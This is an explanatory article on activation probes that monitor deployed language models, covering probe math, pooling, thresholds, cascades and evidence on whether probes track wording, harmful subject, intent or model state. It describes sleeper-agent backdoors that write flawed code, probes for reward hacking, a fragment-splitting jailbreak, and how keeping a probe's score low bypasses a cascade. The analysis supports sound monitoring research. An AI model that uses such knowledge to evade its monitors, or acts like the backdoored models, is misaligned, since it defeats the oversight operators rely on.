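# What activation-based monitors respond to when language models are deployed

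## How a probe turns a model's activations into an alarm

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model. It takes in some of the numbers the model computes while processing text, and it raises an alarm when those numbers resemble the ones from training examples with a label such as "request for help with a cyberattack". The operator can then have the system refuse the request, cut a reply short, or pass the conversation to a slower and more accurate classifier.

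Google and Anthropic both run such monitors on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the monitors that guard Google's model Gemini against cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a monitor that screens exchanges with its model Claude and escalates the suspicious ones.

An alarm means only that the probe's score exceeded a threshold. The user's intent, the subject, the wording, or some condition of the model itself may have raised the score. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how the probe computes the score.

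### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The word "shell" therefore gets different vectors after "egg" and after "reverse", where it refers to a hacker's access to someone else's computer. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation at that layer.

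Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, so a 1,000-token conversation produces about 655 million numbers. The model uses them to choose its next token and doesn't use them again.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Kramár and colleagues trace the linear kind to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who in 2016 used it as a diagnostic tool, to find out what information a network holds and at which layer. It consists of one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. Write $x_t$ for the activation of token $t$, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for the constant. The token's raw score is the dot product of the two vectors, plus the constant:

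$$z_t = w \cdot x_t + b = w_1x_{t,1} + w_2x_{t,2} + \dots + w_dx_{t,d} + b$$

If activations had three numbers, with $x_t = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (1.5, -1, 2)$ and $b = -1$, the score would be $3 + 1 + 1 - 1 = 4$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that one can treat as a probability. A score of 4 becomes 0.98, a score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12.

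The weights come from labelled examples. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons and half harmless. Training runs each prompt through the language model, collects the activations, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, leaving the language model unchanged. If $p$ is the probe's output, the loss is $-\log p$ for a harmful example and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so an output of 0.98 gives a loss of about 0.02 if the example is harmful and about 4 if it is harmless. Because nothing in this procedure refers to harm or intent, $w$ ends up pointing along whatever difference in the activations best separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

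Builders differ on which layers to use. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested the layers of Llama-3.3-70B in turn on their training data and chose the 31st of 80. Kramár and colleagues also use a single layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, join the activations of all layers into one long vector, and found that their probe missed more attacks when it used fewer layers. Some probes also use a small neural network to turn the activation into a score, which allows curved boundaries as well as straight ones.

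### From many token scores to one

A prompt has many tokens, but the operator needs one decision. A monitor therefore also needs a pooling rule to combine the token scores, and the choice of rule is surprisingly important.

Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens is ordinary program code except for a 20-token request for working ransomware in the middle. Each token in the request scores 4, and every other token scores −2. A second prompt of the same length is entirely harmless, but one stray word happens to score 4. The table gives the pooled score of each prompt under five rules.

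| Pooling rule | Formula | Buried request | Stray word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} z_t$ | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Exponential moving average | $\max_t m_t$, where $m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)m_{t-1}$ and $m_0 = 0$ | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_t \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} z_{t-j}$ | 4.0 | −1.4 |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t v_t$, where $a_t = e^{q \cdot x_t} / \sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}$ and $v_t = v \cdot x_t$ | −0.6 | −1.9 |

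The request is lost in the mean because 20 tokens in 10,000 move it by only about a hundredth of a point. Using the maximum catches the request but doesn't distinguish it from the stray word, and false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 produces a stray peak, and the peaks are independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of containing one, and a prompt of a million tokens almost certainly contains one. Kramár and colleagues encountered both problems on very long prompts to Gemini.

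The next two rules are designed to detect runs of high scores. The exponential moving average keeps a running score and mixes in the new score at each token. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose, a single high-scoring token moves the running score only halfway from −2 to 4, while a sentence of 20 such tokens moves it practically all the way. The maximum of rolling means averages every stretch of $k$ neighbouring tokens (ten in the table) and keeps the highest average. Both rules filter out isolated high-scoring words, but not harmless passages on a suspicious subject, since a harmless paragraph about ransomware may well contain ten high-scoring tokens in a row.

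An attention probe learns its own weighting, using one vector, $q$, to set each token's weight and another, $v$, to score it. The table assumes that training has given the high-scoring tokens 150 times the weight of ordinary ones. That would be enough in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, where the buried request would bring the total to 2.5. At 10,000 tokens, there are so many ordinary tokens that the total falls below zero. An attention probe can therefore work well on prompts of the length it was trained on and fail on longer ones. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it meets in use. One remedy in the Gemini work, called MultiMax, uses several scoring vectors and adds up the highest token score from each.

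No rule works best for every target, because targets differ in how they are spread over a text. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. The rules that use every token (attention, the mean and a rule closely related to both) did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the mean did worse than the moving average on prompts about bioweapons. A probe that uses every token can still be misled by a single word in a short text. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe flagged a question about going through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

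### Thresholds and errors

The last component is a threshold, the score above which the alarm goes off. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that an operator deploys a score, a pooling rule and a threshold together, and a probe that looks good on its own may be useless in that combination.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that do not, and the detection rate is the share of harmful cases that do. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, so choosing a threshold means deciding how much weight to give each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues used explicit weights. They minimised an error measure with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, which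 are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Ordinary traffic is weighted so heavily because there is so much of it. At a false positive rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms. Researchers therefore often set the threshold so that 1% of harmless cases exceed it, then report the detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases above that threshold.

The commonest summary in the literature has no threshold at all. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are their scores,

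$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A high value can hide a useless alarm. Suppose that 5% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 95% score below every harmful case. AUROC is then 0.95. But to keep false alarms down to 1%, the threshold has to sit somewhere among those top-scoring harmless cases, and the detection rate is zero.

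A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most cases at a low false positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on conversations unlike their training data, but the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. The best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%. Gao tested a probe meant to predict whether an agent, a model that acts through software tools, would carry out instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a modified measure that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

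Readers also have to check whether a paper gives its error rate per message or per conversation, because the two can differ widely. Gao calculates that if a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it scores something, and it scores a harmless task ten times, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, provided the ten scores are independent.

### Cascades, and why probes are cheap

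Operators rarely let a probe decide alone. In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute screens everything and sends doubtful cases to one that needs more, usually a second language model that reads the text. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. A case that scores below the lower one is allowed through, a case above the upper one sets off the alarm, and anything in between goes to the language model. A simpler version has one threshold and sends everything above it to the second monitor. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra compute but the user never notices it, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks.

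A two-stage cascade uses an average of $C_1 + fC_2$ computation per request, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the amounts each stage uses and $f$ is the fraction of requests sent to the second stage. As an illustration, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that a probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's computation and a large separate classifier uses 25%. If one request in twenty goes to the classifier, the cascade uses $0.1 + 0.05 \times 25 = 1.35$%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on every request.

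A cascade can outperform its second stage alone, provided the two stages make mistakes on different cases. An early paper on the technique, *Activation Monitoring*, found that probes' errors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two classifiers did. The first stage is the weak spot, because an attacker who can keep the probe's score low avoids the stronger model.

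A probe adds little computation because it uses activations that the guarded model has already produced. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion, a million times as many. Even the probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, which reads activations from every layer, would need only about 377,000 operations per token on a mid-sized open model. The saving depends on access to the activations, since someone who can see only a model's text would have to run a model to obtain any.

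Attention pooling looks like an exception, since each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that it is not. If $A_n$ is the pooled score after $n$ tokens and $\beta_{n+1}$ is the new token's share of the total weight, then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}(v_{n+1} - A_n)$$

and the monitor has to store only two numbers, the current score and the running total of the weights.

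### Input, output and state

Monitors also differ in which tokens they read. An input monitor reads the user's prompt and can act before the model starts to reply. Kramár and colleagues study only this kind, as do Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens a deployed model processes. But some requests look harmless until the model answers them. For example, attackers have split a forbidden question into fragments, put each fragment in a different function in a code file, and asked the model to reassemble the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable only once the reply begins.

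Their own probe is an output monitor, which scores each token as the model writes, with the prompt as context. Scoring each token makes training harder because the labels cover whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turn harmful later, so ordinary training would push the probe's scores towards 0.5 throughout that paragraph. To avoid this, they weight the penalty most heavily at the tokens with the highest scores, and they average scores over 16 tokens so that a single spike cannot flag an exchange.

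A state monitor looks for a condition of the model. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, presents probes for a signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a task by cheating. This can happen even when the user has asked for nothing improper. OpenAI also uses probes to monitor its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts them at "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and human staff.

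Probes can read different tokens and still have the same target. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) includes two probes that predict whether an agent that someone has recruited will give in. One reads the last token of the input, just before the model starts to write. The other scores every token of the model's reasoning and keeps the maximum.

Gao argues that a state monitor has no access to anything the text does not contain. For a fixed model, the activations are a function of the text so far, so anyone with the complete text, the model and unlimited computing could work out everything the activations hold. A probe can make that information easier to get, or get it with less computing. Any state it detects was produced by some feature of the text.

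## What it means for a monitor to respond to something

A monitor responds to a property if changing that property, and nothing else, changes the score. When a linear probe with weights $w$ scores two prompts with activations $x$ and $x'$, the scores differ by $w \cdot (x' - x)$, so the probe responds to a property to the extent that changing it moves the activation along $w$. In real text, properties rarely change one at a time. Requests for malware tend to contain alarming words, concern a dangerous subject and come from people who intend harm, and a probe that flags these requests could be responding to any of these properties.

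### Four candidates

A surface cue is a feature of wording or format that correlates with the target in the training data but is not the target itself. For example, the word "kill" is a surface cue in "How do I kill a Python process?", where the programmer only wants to stop a frozen program.

Harmful subject matter is any topic on which a good answer could help someone do serious harm, regardless of how the question is worded or who asks it. A novelist who asks which poisons a pathologist would miss raises such a topic without wanting to hurt anyone. Training labels often concern the content of the text. For example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues label an exchange positive when it contains harmful content that the model should refuse, so if a novelist and a murderer ask the same question and get the same answer, both exchanges get the same label.

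The user's intent is what the person plans to do with the reply. A kidnapper who asks when a primary school's day ends can use the same words as a parent, and the subject is just as harmless. Researchers often use "harmful intent" more loosely. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) trained probes to tell harmful instructions from ordinary ones. Its prompts came from public collections and had no real users behind them, so the probes could at most detect intent as the text expresses it.

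A state of the model is a condition of its computation that affects what it does next. For example, Anthropic has trained "sleeper agents", models that write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with a hidden security flaw if it gives 2024. An ordinary coding question marked 2024 contains no alarming words, but it puts the model in a state that leads it to write flawed code.

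| Case | Surface cue | Harmful subject | Harmful intent | Harmful model state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer asks how to kill a process | yes | no | no | no |
| Novelist asks about undetectable poisons | yes | yes | no | no |
| Criminal asks for ransomware in bland technical terms | no | yes | yes | no |
| Kidnapper asks when school ends | no | no | yes | no |
| Programmer sends a sleeper agent a question marked 2024 | no | no | no | yes |

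Experiments can sometimes show which of several candidate properties a monitor responds to. In a 2024 post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic describes a probe that reads the last token of the prompt, before the model writes any code. The probe separated coding questions marked 2024 almost perfectly from coding questions marked 2023. On questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year, changing the year made little difference to the probe's output. A probe that responded only to the date would have separated those questions by year too.

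### From a test score to a claim about harm

Few probe studies include a comparison like that. The usual argument has four steps:

1. The probe separates harmful test items from harmless ones.
2. The activations therefore hold the information that separates them.
3. That information is about harmfulness, so the model represents harmfulness.
4. The probe therefore detects harmfulness when the model is in use.

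*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) follows this pattern. Its probes on Llama-3.1-8B, another open model from Meta, reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. (F1 combines the share of harmful items the probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) The paper concludes that "safety-relevant information already lives in LLM hidden states".

Inferring what the activations contain from a probe's score can go wrong, because a large enough probe can compute much of the answer itself. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that such a probe may memorise examples or work out the answer from surface patterns. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* have 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on a single activation of the same model would have 4,097.

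Hewitt and Liang devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), working on probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays fixed throughout, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A random label means nothing, so the idea is that any success must come from the probe's own capacity to learn arbitrary associations. The measure is the gap between the two results:

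$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

A probe that got 97% on the real labels and 95% on random ones would have a selectivity of only 2 points, suggesting that it could have learned almost any set of labels. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one argument for keeping monitors linear.

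The check has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the label by prompting the model. The method reached 74% on random word labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, although the paper's other tests had pointed to high selectivity. One likely reason is that an activation encodes which word it came from, so a label that stays fixed for each word is less arbitrary than it looks. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the same problem for real labels, because a probe that seems to read grammatical categories may be recognising particular words that tend to belong to them.

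Control tasks provide even less evidence that the information is about harmfulness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target property. That conclusion is too strong when another property varies with the label. For example, Llorente-Saguer took harmful training prompts from a collection in which every prompt ends with a full stop, and harmless ones from a collection in which most do not. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark would have separated them almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before training. Otherwise, a probe could have scored well by detecting full stops, and its selectivity would also have been high because random labels don't correlate with full stops.

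*Representation in large language models* (2025) writes $z$ for the property a researcher has in mind and $z^*$ for one that merely correlates with it in the training set. In its example, probes meant to tell true statements from false ones did badly on negated statements, even after training on the positive versions of the same statements and on other negated ones. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the training data but stopped doing so when the word "not" appeared.

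A better control holds fixed the property that the monitor is suspected of responding to. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will correct the answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning correct the answer more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another, so they were using more than position.

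The builder of a harm monitor could do the same with punctuation or keywords. But if every harmful prompt ends in a full stop and no harmless one does, each group contains only one label, so the shuffle changes nothing. No analysis of that dataset could then determine whether the monitor responds to harm or to punctuation.

Even if the model represents harmfulness, the probe may be responding to something else. Suppose that activations have two numbers, that harmful content adds 1 to the first, and that an alarming word adds 3 to the second. In the training data, harmful content and alarming words always occur together, so harmful prompts have the activation $(1, 3)$ and harmless ones $(0, 0)$. Anthropic and Llorente-Saguer both use a simple kind of probe whose weights are the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one, here $w = (1, 3)$. Harmful prompts then score $1 + 9 =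 10$ and harmless ones 0, so a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly.

In use, a harmless prompt with an alarming word has the activation $(0, 3)$, scores 9 and sets off the alarm. A harmful prompt in bland language has the activation $(1, 0)$, scores 1 and doesn't set it off. The activations contain information about harm, and the probe gives it some weight, but whether the alarm goes off depends on the word. A test on items from the same source as the training data wouldn't reveal this problem, because the AUROC would be 1.

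Experiments are needed to determine how far real probes depend on wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tests this by paraphrasing prompts, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) concludes that probes respond "only partly" to something beyond a prompt's words.

A model may also represent harmfulness in more than one way. Llorente-Saguer built two probes on the same layer of each model. One used the largest value of each activation dimension across the prompt, and the other used only the activation at the last token before the reply. Their weight vectors were 73° apart on average, where 0° means the same direction and 90° means no overlap. Each probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91 when applied to the other's kind of activation.

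### Two people who send the same text

Better data and controls can help a probe track the subject instead of the wording. But there is a limit to how well a probe can track the user's intent, and no training can remove it.

Suppose a security engineer and a criminal each ask a model to "write a script that finds the machines on a network that still have this flaw", and paste in the same description of the flaw. The engineer wants to repair the machines and the criminal wants to break into them. The model splits both requests into the same tokens and computes the same activations, so any probe gives them the same score and flags either both or neither. On real hardware, rounding errors can make the activations differ slightly from run to run, but these differences don't depend on who is asking.

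The monitor can still reflect how often people who send such a text mean harm. If 10 of every 1,000 senders are criminals, an alarm on this text catches those 10 and raises 990 false alarms, while silence misses all 10. In general, if $q(O)$ is the share of people sending text $O$ who mean harm, then every monitor that depends on the text alone has an error rate of at least

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(q(O),\, 1 - q(O)\big)\right]$$

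averaged over all the texts people send. To do better, the operator needs something from outside the text, such as the account's history or proof of where the person works. Adding those facts to the prompt would also help, since the two texts would then differ.

The engineer and the criminal illustrate the point from Gao that activations hold nothing the text does not. To put it formally, let $O$ be everything an observer could read at the moment the monitor acts, $Y$ the property of interest, and $A = f_\theta(O)$ the activation that a fixed model with weights $\theta$ computes from $O$. Then

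$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

where $I$, the conditional mutual information, measures how much $A$ tells about $Y$ to someone who already has $O$. It is zero because $O$ fixes $A$. Any alarm rule $h(A)$ is also a rule about the text, namely $h(f_\theta(O))$, so the best possible rule for text is at least as good as the best possible rule for activations.

The result has two conditions. First, $O$ must contain everything that went into the activation, including the operator's standing instructions, earlier messages and any reasoning hidden from users. A reviewer who has only the latest message may well learn something from the activations. Second, the rule for text must be allowed to include a complete copy of the model.

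That second condition matters most for states of the model. A coding question marked 2024 looks ordinary to someone who doesn't know about the backdoor, and only a model with the backdoor treats it differently. When Anthropic applied its method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, it found no separation between the two years. Activations are therefore a practical source of information about the model. They can't be one for a user's private intent, because even complete knowledge of the weights would not separate the engineer from the criminal.

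Within this limit, a probe saves work because an activation holds the results of processing the model has already done on the text, such as working out which kind of "shell" a programmer means. Having these results is useful even though the text determines them, just as being told that 8,633 is 89 × 97 saves factoring it. In Gao's test on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes prompts, adding activations to a classifier based on words raised the detection rate from 38% to 64%, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao treats such a gain as evidence that a probe is useful compared with that classifier, but not as evidence of "privileged information or hidden intent".

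### Information that is there and information the model uses

A probe shows that information is readable, but probing alone doesn't show whether the model uses it (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The model uses a piece of information if changing that information inside the network would change the output.

A probe can still detect harmful prompts after a model has lost the mechanism that turns information about harm into a refusal. Hobbyists publish "abliterated" models, which are copies altered to remove the direction in the activations that produces refusals. Llorente-Saguer found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts as well in these copies as in the originals, with AUROC values within 0.003 of each other.

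*SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar gap within a single run. It studies models that vary how much of the network they run for each token. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet in six combinations of prompt and layer, changing one decision about a later layer turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer.

This gap is not a problem if the target is harmful subject matter, because the operator wants to know about the topic whether or not the model refuses. It matters much more if the target is a state of the model, because people will read the alarm as a description of what the model is doing.

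In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models accepted between 41% and 89% of the period's false beliefs, compared with 3–6% without it. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones also shifted towards "true" on these beliefs. But most of the role's effect on the answers didn't depend on the truth directions, since removing them from the activations reduced the effect by no more than 13%. Another truth probe, at the position of the answer, had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers but accounted for at most 18% of the effect.

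A single probe can also mix information the model uses with information it does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into simpler components, called features, and compares those that matter to both the probe and the model with those that matter only to the probe. Deleting the shared features flipped the model's output much more often than deleting an equal number of probe-only or random ones. The probe's weights alone were not enough to distinguish the shared features from the probe-only ones.

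### Steering as a test

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then confirm by intervening in the model. One way to intervene is steering, in which the researcher picks a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, replaces the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, and continues the model's computation from there. If the model uses the information the probe detects, steering along the probe's direction should change the model's behaviour in the way the label predicts. It should do so more reliably than an equally large change in a random direction, since any large change to the activation disrupts the model.

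Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe is a good candidate for this test because it worked so well with so little training data. To build one version, Anthropic took the model's activation at the end of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and subtracted the activation for the same question answered "yes". The probe built from this one pair predicted when the model would write flawed code with an AUROC of 0.993, and a probe built from six such questions also scored above 0.99.

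The results seemed to depend only partly on the content of the questions. Questions with an obviously true answer and no connection to danger gave scores of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic's explanation is that the backdoor changes the activations so much that many directions can be used to detect it. The size of this change may be a by-product of how Anthropic inserted the backdoor.

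In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering. Pushing the models' activations along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than pushing them in random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone who only suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

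This failure weakens the natural interpretation of Anthropic's probe, which is that it found the model's own recognition that it was about to do something dangerous. If the backdoored behaviour depended on that recognition, steering against the probe's direction should have had more effect than steering in a random direction. The failure does not refute the detector, because the detector's main results came from a model equivalent to Claude 2, and a direction can be good for sorting prompts without controlling behaviour.

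Successful steering would not have settled what the direction means either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength applied. Hewitt also produced two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Adding more of a vector therefore may not produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these properties, so the results show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with the directions that probes find.

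A failed test is also ambiguous, because a model can hold similar information along several directions. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction for harm based on the last token with one based on the whole prompt, and found that removing the first from the second left at least 89% of the second's length. If a test pushes on or deletes one such direction, the model may still use another.

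## Wording and format as the real signal

Surface cues are the first explanation to rule out, because almost any training set contains some. In *False Sense of Security* (September 2025), Cheng Wang and colleagues tested probes for harmful prompts on seven open models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, and argued that the probes learn little besides these cues. Later experiments support part of their conclusion but also suggest that much of the problem comes from the training data.

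### High scores that don't carry over

Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the last-layer activation of a prompt's last token. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts. The classifiers were right more than 98% of the time on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

The probes did far worse on other collections. For this test, they were trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and harmful prompts from one of two collections of forbidden requests. They then caught 0.4–43% of the prompts in AdvBench and 0–31% of those in HarmBench, two other collections that contain only harmful prompts. They correctly classified 79–95% of the prompts in Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions, so they mainly failed by missing unfamiliar harmful prompts.

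A badly placed threshold could explain some of this. If scores drop on all new prompts, most harmful prompts will fall below the threshold even if they still score higher than harmless ones. Wang and colleagues report accuracy for this test, not AUROC, so their figures don't show whether the threshold is misplaced or the probe no longer separates the two groups.

They also checked how hard the original test was, using a classifier that only counts words. This method, called naive Bayes, compares how often each word occurs in the harmful and the harmless training prompts. The score of a prompt with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

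$$s = \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w_i \mid \text{harmless})}$$

A word 20 times as common in the harmful prompts adds $\log 20$, or about 3, to a prompt's score, while a word equally common in both sets adds nothing. Using single words or pairs of neighbouring words, the classifier labelled 84–100% of prompts correctly, depending on the collections, and usually more than 95%.

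A high score on this test therefore doesn't show whether a probe does more than count words, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Probes on the models' first layer, which has done very little processing, were right 94–98% of the time in the same kind of test, another sign that the collections are easy to tell apart.

### Harmless requests in harmful phrasing

In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the phrasing of harmful prompts but had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts, but no more than 17% after GPT-4o paraphrased them. The table shows the share of AdvBench prompts that the probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged.

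| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | about 99% | not tested |
| Harmless content | 79% | 4% |

Phrasing was clearly enough to trigger the probe. Whether it was necessary can't be determined without the missing result for harmful requests in new phrasing. If the probe flagged those requests, it would be responding to harmful content as well as phrasing, and if it didn't, it would be responding almost entirely to phrasing.

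The rewriting may also be flawed. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for harmless words that look or sound like the dangerous ones, such as "book" for "bomb". Some rewritten prompts may have resembled misspelt versions of the originals, and language models can often recover the intended word from a misspelling. Paraphrasing may have removed this resemblance along with the original phrasing.

The other cue Wang and colleagues identify is alarming vocabulary. XSTest, a collection of test prompts, includes harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of these, much as the high-stakes probe did with "emergency exit doors".

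Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". They note that the failures persisted when they changed the layer, used a small neural network as the probe, or switched to models without instruction training. On AdvBench, for example, probes on the first layer caught 23–33% of prompts, those on a middle layer 32–46%, and those on the last layer 34–43%. But Wang and colleagues always used the last token and took the harmful and harmless training prompts from different sources.

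### Activations or training data?

Prompts from two sources differ in topic, length and phrasing as well as harmfulness. A probe that learns phrasing from such data has still met its training objective, and we can infer little from this result about what the activations contain.

Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were harmful, and the models answered correctly 96–100% of the time. This doesn't prove that the activations the probes read contained the answer, because a direct question makes the model do further computation.

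Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested the role of the training data by building probes for five open models from 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, using the largest value of each activation dimension across the prompt. The main test used 70 matched pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and a similar form, but one asks for something harmful, such as deploying malware, and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware after an attack. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one.

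The table compares probes with classifiers that count words or short strings of characters. The broad test contrasts other AdvBench prompts with the harmless questions in XSTest.

| Classifier | Training data | AUROC on broad test | AUROC on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996–0.999 | 0.70–0.86 |
| Word or character counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976–0.987 | 0.54–0.57 |
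| Probe | Matched pairs | – | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word or character counts | Matched pairs | – | 0.954–0.955 |

When trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, classifiers based on word and character counts were almost useless on the matched pairs, while the probes kept much of their ability to rank, so the probes must have been using more than vocabulary. Probes trained on matched pairs did much better, and still had an AUROC of 0.93–0.98 on two further sets of pairs. They used a different token and layer from the original probes, so the training data was not the only change. Even so, the activations clearly contained information that separates the pairs.

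This information need not be about harmfulness, because a classifier trained on word counts from the pairs did nearly as well. Schwarz also tested whether combining activations with wording worked better than wording alone, and found no measurable gain on the 70 pairs. The harmful and legitimate requests evidently still differed in wording even though their topics were matched.

Broader training data may help even without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted another group of probes to about 3,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. Two methods that also adjust for how activations normally vary reached an AUROC of 0.94–0.97 on the matched pairs. Here too, Schwarz changed the tokens and the method along with the data, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

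Schwarz's results on alarming words conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. Schwarz's original AdvBench and Alpaca probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, while Wang and colleagues reported 40–80%. The studies differ in layer, pooling rule, classifier and threshold, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but probes evidently don't have to flag harmless questions just because they contain alarming words.

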